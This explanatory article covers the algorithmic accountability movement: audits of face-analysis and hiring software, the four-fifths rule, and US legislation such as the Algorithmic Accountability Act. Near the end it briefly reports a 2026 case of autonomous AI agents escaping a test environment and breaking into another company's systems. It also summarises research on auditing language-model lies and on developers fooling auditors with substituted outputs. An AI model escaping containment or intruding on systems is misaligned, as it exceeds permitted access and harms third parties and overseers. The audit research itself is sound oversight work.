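# The algorithmic accountability movement: audits, redress and regulation of AI harms

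## Who makes up the movement and what it asks for

The algorithmic accountability movement is a loose group of researchers, advocacy organisations and legislators concerned with the harm that automated decision systems do to people. These systems are software that makes or guides decisions about people, such as who gets a job interview, a loan or a flat. The movement wants to require whoever builds or uses such a system to explain it, have it tested and answer for the harm it does. Its two best-known organisations are the Algorithmic Justice League, which the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini founded in 2016, and the AI Now Institute, which Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded in 2017. Many in the movement also criticise AI policy that prioritises existential risk, the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

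A lawsuit from January 2026 shows the kind of grievance they have in mind. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik were tired of sending job applications that seemed to disappear, Fortune (2026) reported. In *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, a class action, they allege that Eightfold, whose software Microsoft, PayPal and other large employers use to vet candidates, collected "sensitive and often inaccurate information" about applicants and scored each of them from 0 to 5. They also allege, according to the National Law Review, that the system discarded low scorers before a person saw their applications. "I deserve to know what's being collected about me," Kistler told the *New York Times*, in an interview excerpted in Legal Reader's *Job-Seekers Sue Eightfold AI for “Gatekeeping” Resumes* (2026). By April 2026 the case was on the docket of the federal court for Northern California, according to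 Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026).

Kistler and Bhaumik complain that the scores were secret, not that they were biased. Their case rests mainly on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the US law that lets people see and dispute the files that credit agencies keep on them. It helps distinguish three demands that are often made together: audits, regulation and redress. An algorithmic audit is a structured test of an automated system against a stated standard. An auditor of Eightfold would take the scores of thousands of applicants and check whether they predict anything, or whether one group does worse than another, but the results would not reveal what is in Kistler's own file. Regulation binds companies in advance, for example by making them tell applicants about the software or test it before use. Redress is what a harmed person can obtain afterwards: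 an explanation, a correction, an appeal, compensation or a court order. If the plaintiffs are right about the law, Eightfold would have to give every applicant a copy of their report even if an audit found no bias. Correcting Kistler's file, in turn, would not stop a biased tool from being used on other applicants.

### The Algorithmic Justice League

Buolamwini became known for her research, especially Gender Shades, a 2018 audit of commercial face-analysis software that she carried out with Timnit Gebru. From early on, the League has combined such research with art and campaigning. Her spoken-word video *AI, Ain't I a Woman?* shows face-analysis software mislabelling famous Black women, and the 2020 documentary *Coded Bias* follows her work. Buolamwini gave a rationale for this combination in her doctoral thesis, which argued for "evocative audits" that show what a biased system does to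 one particular person. She returned to the idea in *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of professional AI auditors written with Sasha Costanza-Chock and Deborah Raji.

The League's campaign on face scans at US airports puts this into practice. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, photographs travellers and matches the pictures against their identity documents. It first described the scheme as a pilot. By May 2025 the scans had reached more than 250 airports, and Biometric Update's *Report calls for halt to TSA’s ‘facial recognition experiment’* gave the planned total as 430. In 2023 the League launched Freedom Flyers, which told travellers they had a right to refuse the scan and asked them to fill in a scorecard about their experience at the checkpoint. Hundreds did, from 91 airports. Buolamwini, Raman and Dean published the results in July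 2025 in the League's *Comply To Fly?*, which mainly covers the fifteen months from 1 March 2024.

Their main finding is that the TSA's voluntary facial recognition programme did not feel voluntary. In Marketplace's *Travelers aren't big fans of TSA's facial recognition program, report finds* (2025), Buolamwini said that 74% of the people surveyed had not known they could opt out. According to a League press release in the University of Oxford's *Dr Joy Buolamwini and AJL Release Report on TSA’s Facial Recognition Technology*, 56% saw no sign or notice about it. Some travellers had trouble when they refused. One in San Francisco waited about ten minutes while officers looked for the right equipment. Another, in Fort Lauderdale, asked to skip the photograph, and an angry officer said the camera had already taken it. The TSA says that anyone may decline.

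Fight for the Future's *Bombshell airport facial recognition report today* (2025) has a headline figure of 80% for respondents worried about the collection of face data. That figure cannot be taken to represent travellers in general, because the respondents chose to take part in a campaign against the scans, and those who had quarrelled with an officer had more reason to respond. The 74% figure may be more reliable. People who find a privacy campaign probably know more about opting out than the average passenger does, so the true share of the unaware could be even higher. Even without a representative sample, the testimonies establish that some officers treated a legal refusal as an offence.

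Buolamwini and colleagues asked the TSA to halt the scans while the public debates them. If Congress then approves a programme, they want it to be opt-in, because a tired passenger facing a uniformed officer has little power to bargain. They also want the TSA to prevent and remedy disrespectful treatment of people who refuse. A coalition letter that the privacy group EPIC (2024) published had already asked Congress to freeze the expansion, and it included a photograph from the League of an opt-out sign half hidden behind barriers at Boston's Logan airport.

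### AI Now and the impact assessment

AI Now began closer to government. Crawford worked at Microsoft Research and Whittaker at Google when they founded it, and Route Fifty's *Assessing the impact of algorithms* (2018) introduced it to state and local officials as an institute at New York University. In April 2018, *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz, Crawford and Whittaker, 2018) proposed a procedure for public agencies. An impact assessment is a documented study, carried out before and during a system's use, of whom the system may harm and what is done about it. The procedure was modelled on American environmental law, which requires federal agencies to write up a project's likely effects on the human environment.

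Under the proposal, an agency that wants software to rank welfare claims for fraud checks would first publish its definition of an automated decision system, so that nobody could exempt a tool by calling it something else. It would then disclose the software's purpose and scope, assess its own plans for bias and error, and explain how outside researchers could examine the system once it was running. The public would comment on all this before the agency committed to the system. People who thought the assessment inadequate, or whom the system harmed, would have a formal way to challenge it. Reisman and colleagues wanted these requirements to apply however an agency acquired a system, because the data company Palantir had given its analytics platform to the New Orleans police for free, which made it less visible to the city council than a purchase would have been.

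Reisman and colleagues had modest expectations for algorithmic impact assessments. They wrote that environmental impact statements had by no means solved environmental degradation, but had made agencies more sensitive to it and had informed the public. The weak point of the procedure is that agencies assess software they want to use, so much depends on outside researchers and the right of challenge. Reisman and colleagues thought European data protection assessments lacked both. The procedure also applies only to the public sector. Eightfold's customers are mostly private firms, and an assessment of this kind would not have covered Kistler's case. The proposed US Algorithmic Accountability Act would put a comparable duty on companies.

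### Who does the testing

Algorithmic audits come in three kinds, according to who does them. Internal audits are the work of the company's own staff. For a commissioned audit the company hires an outside firm. An independent audit is the work of journalists, academics, regulators or campaigners who have no contract with the company, and often no permission either. (*Who Audits the Auditors?* uses the terms first-, second- and third-party.)

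Internal auditors have full access but can publish almost nothing. A rare exception was Amazon's 2018 decision to abandon a hiring algorithm, which became news after an internal review had found that the algorithm discriminated against women. Independent auditors can publish what they like, but they may have to scrape their own data, and one journalist told Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini that the US anti-hacking statute "constantly hangs as a specter" over the work. In their survey, no internal auditor reported lacking access to data or technical details, but 58% of commissioned auditors and 50% of independent ones did. The groups were very small (12 internal auditors, 16 commissioned, 11 independent), so only the gap between internal auditors and the other two groups deserves much weight.

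Commissioned audits cause the most trouble. HireVue and pymetrics, which sell software for screening job candidates, each paid for one. HireVue hired ORCAA, the auditing firm of the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, and then drew criticism for misrepresenting the results and for making readers sign a non-disclosure agreement to see the report. Pymetrics was more open. It let academic contractors examine its code, and they presented the full method and results at a peer-reviewed conference. But several pymetrics employees were co-authors, and the company marketed the study it had funded as a "third-party audit". Other researchers in the field protested this in an open letter.

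The fear behind these disputes is that a company could use a weak audit to answer every complaint by pointing to a certificate. The survey, which drew 152 responses, suggests that auditors have little power to prevent this. Of 43 who answered the question, 28 said that the companies they audited would not commit to fixing problems by a set date. Four in five had recommended changes that the company never made. Although 82% of respondents wanted the law to make companies disclose audit results, only four auditors could link to any results of their own. O'Neil said she could not insist on publication because clients "simply won't hire me". Several interviewees said that corporate lawyers discourage audits because a firm that finds discrimination in its own system has to fix it and may be liable for it. Full publication could also help competitors or people who want to game the system.

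Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini concluded that the law should require independent audits against clear standards and make companies publish the key findings. They also wanted companies to notify people when they use an automated system to assess them. Their respondents backed compulsory audits almost unanimously (95%) but split about evenly on whether the law should define what an audit is. Some feared that a loose definition would attract what Liz O'Sullivan, who ran the audit firm Parity, called "disingenuous businesses". O'Neil feared a definition so narrow that passing an audit would mean little. Requiring audits also leaves open who picks and pays the auditor. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) points to other industries in which auditors were compromised because the firms they inspected had selected, paid or employed them. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*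 (2024) describes a field that traditional audit firms, standards bodies and venture capital were already shaping.

### The arithmetic of adverse impact

An audit needs a standard, and for hiring tools there is an old one. Adverse impact means that a neutral-looking selection method chooses one group at a substantially lower rate than another; US civil rights law calls it disparate impact. The impact ratio puts a number on it:

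impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact, so the software just passes. If it had advanced 39 women, the ratio would be 0.78 and it would fail.

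That sharp cutoff is one reason the rule is only a rule of thumb. It is not the legal test of discrimination, and it ignores sample size. With 200 applicants, the gap between selection rates of 50% and 40% could easily be luck, because it is only about 1.4 standard errors and statisticians usually want about 2. With 10,000 men and 10,000 women at the same rates, the gap is about 14 standard errors and very unlikely to be luck, yet the ratio is still 0.8. A plaintiff can use such statistics in court whether the ratio is above or below 0.8. An employer with a bad ratio can still win by showing that its selection method is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

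The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, according to the law firm NT Lakis. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional because they encourage employers to take race into account. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed them from its own regulations. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law against job discrimination, also planned to rescind its part, with final action projected for November 2026, according to the National Law Review. In a reply summarised by the law firm Husch Blackwell, former agency leaders object that the department relied on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined, and disregarded decades of Supreme Court decisions that enforced disparate impact law as written.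 Auditors can still compute the ratio if the guidelines are rescinded, but a low ratio would carry less official weight.

### From audits to company power

AI Now drew a harsher conclusion than the League did from the weakness of audits. *AI Now 2023 Landscape* (Kak and Myers West, 2023) includes a chapter on moving beyond audits, which begins with the lack of a clear standard. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to undergo independent audits, but Kak and Myers West objected that the standard, "systemic risks to fundamental rights", is so broad that whoever does the audit can confine it to the issues that least threaten their own interests. Some systems may be impossible to audit. O'Neil herself had said she would never take on Facebook, because the harms were too diffuse for any template. Kak and Myers West also worried that testing a system for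 accuracy or bias does not address whether its job is just, even if it does that job perfectly.

Much of this argument fits social media better than hiring, where the harm is narrower and auditors can at least compute a ratio. Even so, Kak and Myers West thought bias testing deficient because it happens in laboratory-like conditions, away from the managers who defer to the scores in practice. They preferred inspection by a regulator investigating a specific legal breach. Their examples include the Australian competition authority's examination of the travel site Trivago's ranking algorithm. Inspectors in such cases could weigh the code alongside other evidence, including testimony from executives.

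By this time neither founder was running the institute. Whittaker had become president of the Signal Foundation, which makes the encrypted messaging app Signal, in 2022, but still contributed to AI Now's reports. Crawford was a research professor at the University of Southern California and had published *Atlas of AI*, a book on the minerals, labour and data that go into AI.

In *Artificial Power*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) argue that the important question is whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society, not whether ChatGPT is useful. They call it "blinkered" to ask whether one AI system or another is good or bad. Their programme relies on organised labour, antitrust cases and outright bans on the most harmful uses. Some of their supporting material is already out of date, particularly on how often AI systems fail at basic tasks, because the models have improved a great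 deal since mid-2025. This doesn't undermine their central argument, which they say holds whether or not the technology works well. If anything, better products would make the companies stronger.

The programme still includes testing, provided that the industry is not "grading its own homework". In September 2026 Kak, by then co-executive director, was still arguing that regulation needs "a structure that doesn't rely on this industry's permission", according to the AI Now Institute's press page.

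## What independent measurements of AI products have found

Gender Shades was an independent audit that required no permission from the companies it covered. In 2017, Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ all offered services that predicted a person's gender from a photograph. Any software developer could submit photographs and see the results, so an auditor could do the same and count the errors.

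For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) built their own set of test faces because existing sets had too few darker-skinned people. Light-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a US government test set, and 86.2% of another called Adience. Only 4.4% of the people in IJB-A were darker-skinned women, so a face-analysis service could fail on most of them and still score well. The new set used the official portraits of 1,270 parliamentarians from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments have many women, and the mix of countries provided many people with dark skin and many with light skin. The portraits were also easy to analyse because the subjects face the camera and hold still.

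A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (palest) to VI (darkest) and helps doctors judge the risk of skin cancer. Buolamwini and Gebru classed types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. They used skin type rather than race because people who identify as Black have many shades of skin and racial categories differ between countries. They inferred gender from names, titles and appearance, and used only two categories because the services offered only two.

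Sorting the faces by both gender and skin type gave four subgroups, with these error rates:

| Service | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Microsoft's overall error rate of 6.3% amounts to about 80 mistakes among 1,270 people. About 56 of those mistakes were among the roughly 271 darker-skinned women, an error rate of 20.8%. These women were about a fifth of the people tested but accounted for 70% of the errors, which a customer who saw only the overall rate would not have known. IBM and Face++ were wrong about roughly one darker-skinned woman in three, on a task where random guessing would be wrong half the time.

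Buolamwini and Gebru found the same pattern when they looked at South Africa alone. They ran this check because the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the gap. The South African portraits had comparable resolution, and 91 of the 437 members had lighter skin. Microsoft's classifier misjudged 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and nobody else. Only about 27 of the South Africans were lighter-skinned women, so the true error rate for that group could be as high as about 11% despite the perfect score, but that would still be less than half the rate for darker-skinned women.

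The check makes image quality an unlikely main cause, but it doesn't show that skin colour was the cause. Face++ did as well on darker men as on lighter men. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that darker skin may go together with face shapes, or ways of presenting gender, that were rare in the companies' training pictures.

### Did naming the companies work?

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their findings to the three companies in December 2017, about seven weeks before the press named the companies. IBM released a new version after 66 days, and Microsoft and Face++ did so after about 190. In August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini ran the same portraits through the new versions. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 percentage points at IBM, about 19 at Microsoft and 30.4 at Face++. It was now about 1.5% at Microsoft but still 17% at IBM.

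They also tested two companies that the first study had not covered. Amazon's Rekognition got the gender of darker-skinned women wrong 31.37% of the time, and software from Kairos, a smaller firm, did so 22.50% of the time. Neither made any mistakes on lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini told the Associated Press that she had not expected Amazon to be a year behind its competitors, as O'Brien (2019) reported in *Face recognition researcher fights Amazon over biased AI*.

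Public naming probably sped up the fixes, at least at IBM. The timing fits, and both IBM and Microsoft referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates. IBM's chief scientist for research, Ruchir Puri, told O'Brien he had answered Buolamwini's email "pretty much right away". The comparison with Amazon adds little to the case, because nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017. If Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women had been 50% then, it would have improved about as much as IBM did, without being named. Raji and Buolamwini also did not choose the two unnamed companies at random. They picked Amazon because it was promoting its software to police, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first study.

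Some of the improvement may also be specific to the test. The companies never received the set of portraits, but the paper contained enough detail to rebuild it, and IBM made its own version. Efforts to improve accuracy also compromised privacy. To study diversity, IBM assembled a new collection of a million faces from Flickr without giving the people who had uploaded the pictures a chance to agree to that use.

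### Guessing gender and identifying a person

Amazon had sold Rekognition to law enforcement agencies, and it objected strongly to the re-test. In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, the head of artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud division, argued that the researchers had tested facial analysis, by having the software guess people's gender, while police use facial recognition, which matches one picture of a face to another. He said the two rely on different technology and training data. *Note to Press*, from the technology think tank ITIF, added that police do not use software to find out the gender of the people they meet. Both also complained that the re-test ignored confidence scores, the software's estimates of how likely a result is to be correct. Amazon recommended that police disregard any match with a score below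 99%.

The first objection is correct but limited. An error rate for gender classification does not measure how often Rekognition would pick out the wrong suspect, and newspapers that confused the two misled their readers. The point about confidence is weaker. ITIF cited IBM's replication, which found an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, where Raji and Buolamwini had found 16.97%. IBM got the lower figure by counting only answers given with more than 99% confidence. But in Gender Shades, IBM's software was least confident about darker-skinned women, so a strict threshold would leave more of them without an answer. Microsoft and Face++ returned no confidence scores in 2017, so their customers could not have applied a threshold.

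Amazon's AWS tested a newer version of the software on more than 12,000 pictures of people from six ethnic groups and reported no significant difference in how accurately it guessed gender. It also compared parliamentary portraits with a million other faces and found no false matches at 99% confidence. These results deserve some weight, but the AWS post doesn't break them down by skin type, and "African American" covers a wide range of shades. The post also omits how many correct matches the software missed, which matters because a system can avoid false matches by rarely declaring a match.

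Buolamwini replied that a company with one biased face product probably has others, according to Inquirer Technology's *Researchers say Amazon face-detection technology shows bias*. In April 2019 a group of AI scholars, including Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, agreed with her, writing in a letter that O'Brien quotes that "bias found in one system is cause for concern in the other". In *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, Buolamwini (2019) told a House committee that facial analysis can do harm without identifying anyone, for instance if police use it to search video for people of a certain skin tone.

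Later in 2019, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, measured whether face recognition itself had a racial gap. It tested 189 algorithms, which covered most of the industry. In one task, the software had to decide whether two photographs showed the same person, and a false positive meant that it matched two different people. Depending on the algorithm, false positives were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, and African American women often had the highest rate. If a system wrongly matched one in 10,000 pairs of white strangers, a hundredfold gap would mean that it wrongly matched one in 100 pairs of Black strangers. The scholars were therefore right to be concerned, although Gender Shades could not have established that recognition had a racial gap. Because the gap varied so much between algorithms,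 the industry's overall record is a poor guide to any one product.

In June 2020, after large protests against racism in the United States, IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its software for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until a federal law regulated the technology. The software versions behind all these error rates are long out of date, so the figures do not describe products on sale in 2026. Amazon and Kairos had each released an update before the re-test appeared. The method is still useful, because any overall accuracy figure can hide poor results for a subgroup.

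### Hiring software, one job at a time

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in a much larger study of pymetrics, the hiring software company that had paid academics to audit its code. Their paper, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, uses the company's records from December 2018 to December 2022, which cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Pymetrics provided the data voluntarily. It could ask for confidential information to be removed before publication but could not veto the findings.

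Applicants to employers that used pymetrics played 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, trust and processing speed. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish how at least 50 current employees in the role played from how random people in its database played. The model gave every applicant a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 meant "recommend". On average, 42% of applications were not recommended. With about 2,400 applications per position, a person was unlikely to look at those again.

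Pymetrics had earlier analysed its own results with all positions pooled and found nothing that would prompt legal scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues got the same answer when they pooled the positions. The software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. But the federal guidelines apply that rule to each job separately, and pooling can hide a failure in an individual job.

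Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for a warehouse job, and the same numbers apply for a job in finance. The software recommends 60 people from each group for the warehouse job. For the finance job, it recommends 45 white applicants and 30 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.67, which fails. Across both jobs, it recommends 90 of the 200 Black applicants (45%) and 105 of the 200 white applicants (52.5%). The pooled ratio is 0.86, so the software passes.

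Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* has a similar example in which the software favours Black applicants for the warehouse job, so two opposite biases cancel out. Cancelling isn't necessary, as the numbers above show, because fair jobs can dilute unfair ones. It was probably not the main mechanism at pymetrics, where only about 0.5% of positions had an adverse impact on white applicants.

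When positions were tested individually, 82 of the 772 where enough people had stated their race (10.6%) showed adverse impact on Black applicants. Each had a ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant gap, after a correction for the false positives that hundreds of tests produce. Without the correction, the share is 17.6%. The 82 positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black people, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. Stanford HAI gives the 25.9% as a share of applicants, but it is a share of applications. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions showed adverse impact. If the software had recommended both groups at the rate of the most-recommended group in these positions, about 11,500 more applications from Black people and 29,300 more from Asian people would have advanced.

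Pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model before use, and academics it paid confirmed this for the seven models they inspected. That is compatible with the study's finding of racial disparities, because a model can pass a bias test on its makers' data and still produce disparities among actual applicants. In an interview with Smith (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, Bana guessed that behaviour in the games stands in for race. For example, one game measures risk tolerance by having people pop balloons, and someone near the poverty line may play it differently from someone who has never missed a meal. She stressed that the study has no causal evidence. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

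Only 40% of applicants stated their race, so Bommasani and colleagues had to leave out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who did. They think they therefore undercounted the problem. They probably did undercount the affected applications, but their percentages could be too high or too low if applicants who stated their race differ from those who didn't. The study also didn't measure how well applicants would have done the job. This doesn't affect the finding of adverse impact, but an employer could still defend the software as job-related. The study doesn't show that the software was worse than the alternatives, either. In an earlier experiment, researchers sent made-up applications to large US companies and found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7% of positions. The two studies' percentages measure different things, but the experiment shows that hiring without pymetrics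 was not free of bias.

### Rejected everywhere

Employers that share a vendor may also share its mistakes. Pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days, so one bad performance could count against someone in applications to several employers. In 42 cases, different employers used the same model, so someone who applied to both would get the same score.

Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4%, or about 21 people, were not recommended for any of them. By a rough calculation, only about 0.02% would have been turned away from all ten if each position had independently turned away the average 42% of applicants. The sample for four applications was much larger, at almost 36,000 people, and 10% of them were turned away every time, compared with about 3% by the same rough calculation. Bommasani and colleagues instead calculated the chance rate from the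 actual positions people applied to, and the observed rate was significantly higher for every number of applications.

Some of these people may have been weak candidates whom any recruiter would have turned down. To test whether ordinary hiring shows the same pattern, Bommasani and colleagues looked at the experiment with made-up applications and found that rejections there matched what chance would produce. But those applications were designed to be equally appealing, so the experiment included no weak candidates who might fail everywhere. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of a shared vendor from the effect of ability. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that, without a measure of applicant quality, their finding on repeated rejection is less secure than the one on race.

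A simulation had more hopeful results. Pymetrics ran a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models, and every applicant was recommended by at least 52. But to bring the risk of getting no recommendations below 0.1%, people would have to apply to 25 positions of the kind that similar applicants chose, compared with 10 if the models were independent. In the real data, 84% of applicants applied to only one position.

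### What outsiders can learn at each level of access

Gender Shades needed only a good set of photographs and answers from a publicly available service. The pymetrics study required the company's records, because outsiders cannot send test applicants to a hiring model that runs inside an employer's system. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their results will discourage other vendors from sharing records, and want legislators to consider giving researchers a legal right of access.

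Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) found in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that how much access an audit needs depends on the question. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied how much of a model the networks could access, how many queries they could make and how much computing capacity they had.

The first task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups on average. Seeing only the model's final answers was nearly enough, and seeing its inner workings helped little. This makes sense because the gap is the difference between two averages of those answers. More queries and a larger auditor reduced the error considerably. For bias audits like Gender Shades, a company that refuses to open up its model could offer more queries instead.

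That bargain fails if the company cheats. In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no answers could not detect this at all, however many queries it made. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.5. Adding the model's raw scores and then its hidden layers, the intermediate calculations between input and answer, raised the average to about 0.7. Bommasani and colleagues were in a similar position when pymetrics ran the simulation for them, since the outputs alone could not have proved that the company ran the right models. (Nothing suggests that it didn't.)

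The third task was to detect lies by large language models. Given 3,000 example conversations but no access to the model's hidden layers, the auditor scored 0.90 on the same scale. With access to one hidden layer, it scored 0.92 from only 100 conversations and 0.98 from 3,000. Deeper layers added almost nothing. But even an auditor with full access averaged only 0.67 on kinds of lies that were not in its training examples, so the higher scores overstate how much extra access helps against unfamiliar lies.

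The first two tasks used small artificial models with five inputs, so the numbers may not apply to commercial products, though the reasoning about averages and cheating should. Outsiders often get far less access than these experiments assume. Goyal and colleagues describe a 2026 case in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers carried out the only external investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

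## What laws and court cases have delivered

Most companies in the United States can still decide for themselves whether to test the software they use to judge people. Democrats in Congress have tried to change that with the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which EPIC (2025) has supported since it was first introduced in 2019. They have introduced it four times, and it has never passed. A bill lapses if it has not become law when the two-year Congress ends, and BillTrack50's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022* (2022) marks the second version as dead on 3 January 2023. LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025), a tracking page, showed the Senate bill for the fourth version still in committee in September 2026, and the House bill had not moved by August. LegiScan counted 31 House sponsors, all Democrats, in a chamber with a Republican majority. The fourth version will lapse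 in January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

### What the bill would require

The *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025*, which Senator Ron Wyden introduced in June 2025, would apply to "critical decisions", defined as those that significantly affect a person's access to education, work, utilities, family planning, financial services, healthcare, housing or legal services, or the price and terms of that access. A company that uses software in such decisions would be covered if it takes in more than $50 million a year on average, is worth more than $250 million, or uses identifying information about more than a million people, households or devices for automated decisions. Vendors that supply these companies would be covered if they have at least $5 million in receipts or are worth at least $25 million. A large employer and the firm that sells it scoring software would both have duties.

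An employer that wanted a scoring tool to replace its recruiters' first reading of applications would have to describe how the recruiters made the decision and what harm that had done. It would have to test the tool for privacy risks and performance, explain what it counts as success, and look for differences by race, sex, age, disability and other characteristics, including combinations of them. Once the tool was running, the employer would compare its live results with the test results. It would also record whom it had consulted and why it had rejected any of their advice. If it found a likely serious harm, it would have to try to remove or reduce it, and justify whatever it left in place.

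The bill's provisions on redress are weaker. The company must assess how far it gives people notice, an explanation, an appeal or a way to opt out, but the bill does not directly require it to offer any of these. An employer without an appeals process could meet the assessment requirement by reporting that it has none.

The company would keep the full assessment internal and send a summary to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, before putting a new system into use and every year afterward. The FTC would publish an annual report on general trends and run a searchable public repository. Erin Kistler could use the repository to find out that an employer scores applicants with software, possibly where the data comes from, and how to appeal if the employer allows it. She could not look up her own score. She also might not learn whether the tool had treated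 some groups worse, because the repository would be required to list the type of performance measure but not the results.

Under the bill, the FTC, state attorneys general and other authorised state officials could sue companies that broke the rules. The bill has no provision for individuals to sue. It would leave state and local laws in place, including stricter ones. The FTC would have two years to write the regulations, which would take effect two years after that. If the bill became law in the last days of this Congress, companies might have no duties until about January 2031.

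### The case against the bill

Business groups object mainly to the bill's burden on companies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022) told Congress that it would create "new layers of bureaucracy and approvals" and leave many companies waiting for the FTC to clear low-risk software. But the current text requires companies to file a summary and doesn't make them wait for approval. *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 Section-by-Section* (2022), from Senator Baldwin's office, describes the version the Chamber criticized as also requiring reports but not approval.

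The Chamber had a better point about breadth. The bill's definition of an automated decision system includes any software whose output "serves as a basis for a decision or judgment". A large landlord that ranks tenants with a spreadsheet formula would probably have to assess the formula. In *How to Fix the Algorithmic Accountability Act* (2019), Joshua New of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, objected that companies update software constantly but the first version of the bill gave no guidance on how assessments should fit around minor updates. The 2025 version calls the assessment "ongoing" and leaves such details largely to the FTC.

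The sponsors answer that their bill is modest. *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023* (Senator Wyden's office, 2023) contrasts it with proposals for new agencies, "burdensome licensing regimes" or broad new kinds of liability. It cites several failures that testing might have prevented, including a system that denied patients pain medication because it had counted their pets' prescriptions as their own. In *Wyden, Booker and Clarke Introduce Bill to Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Senator Wyden's office, 2023), Senator Cory Booker adds the example of hospital software that understated the health needs of Black patients. Representative Yvette Clarke, who leads the House version, argued that safety and equity do not require sacrificing innovation, according to Congresswoman Clarke's office (2025). None of these statements estimates the cost of compliance, so they answer the complaint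 about the kind of regulation better than the complaint about cost.

New also thought it wrong to hold algorithms to a stricter standard than people, because a decision that can seriously harm someone should be treated the same whoever or whatever makes it. Later versions of the bill partly address this objection by making companies examine the process that the software replaces. Mökander, Juneja and colleagues (2022), in *US Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 vs. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, welcomed the comparison because human judgement has biases too. But an employer that relies only on human recruiters would still have no duties under the bill. One reason to treat software differently is that a single vendor's model can repeat the same mistake at many employers, as the pymetrics study suggested.

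Mökander and colleagues were more worried about vagueness. The duty to consult affected groups applies only "to the extent possible", and companies choose their own definition of good performance. A lender could show that it approves the same proportion of applicants from every group while giving some groups smaller loans. It could also avoid testing for racial differences by no longer collecting data on race, because it has to test only where it has the information. The 2025 text keeps these features, although it mentions using postcodes and other indirect clues to fill gaps in the data. Baldwin's office had defended the flexibility, arguing that nobody had yet settled what a "good enough" assessment is. Companies would therefore record which requirements they could not meet, and why. These records would show the FTC where assessments fall short, but the agency would still have to decide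 which explanations to accept.

Companies would also assess themselves. The bill mentions independent auditing only as one way of consulting outsiders, and doesn't require it. New wanted companies to publish their assessments with trade secrets removed, so that organisations such as Consumer Reports could interpret them for the public. (New would also have made the assessments voluntary, and given companies that did them well 30 or 60 days to fix a problem before the FTC could act.) The sponsors rely instead on the FTC, which could hire 75 more people to supervise companies across the economy. Because the FTC has no authority over government agencies, the bill wouldn't cover some important systems. Mökander and colleagues give the example of software that helps local governments decide which families to investigate for child neglect or abuse.

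### New York City tries compulsory audits

New York City went further in one respect by requiring an outside audit. Its Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and covers automated tools that employers use to choose people for jobs or promotions. Every year, the employer must have an independent auditor calculate the tool's impact ratios by sex, race and the two combined, and must publish a summary. It must also tell candidates about the tool. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation. The law sets no minimum ratio, so it allows an employer that publishes an impact ratio of 0.5 to keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

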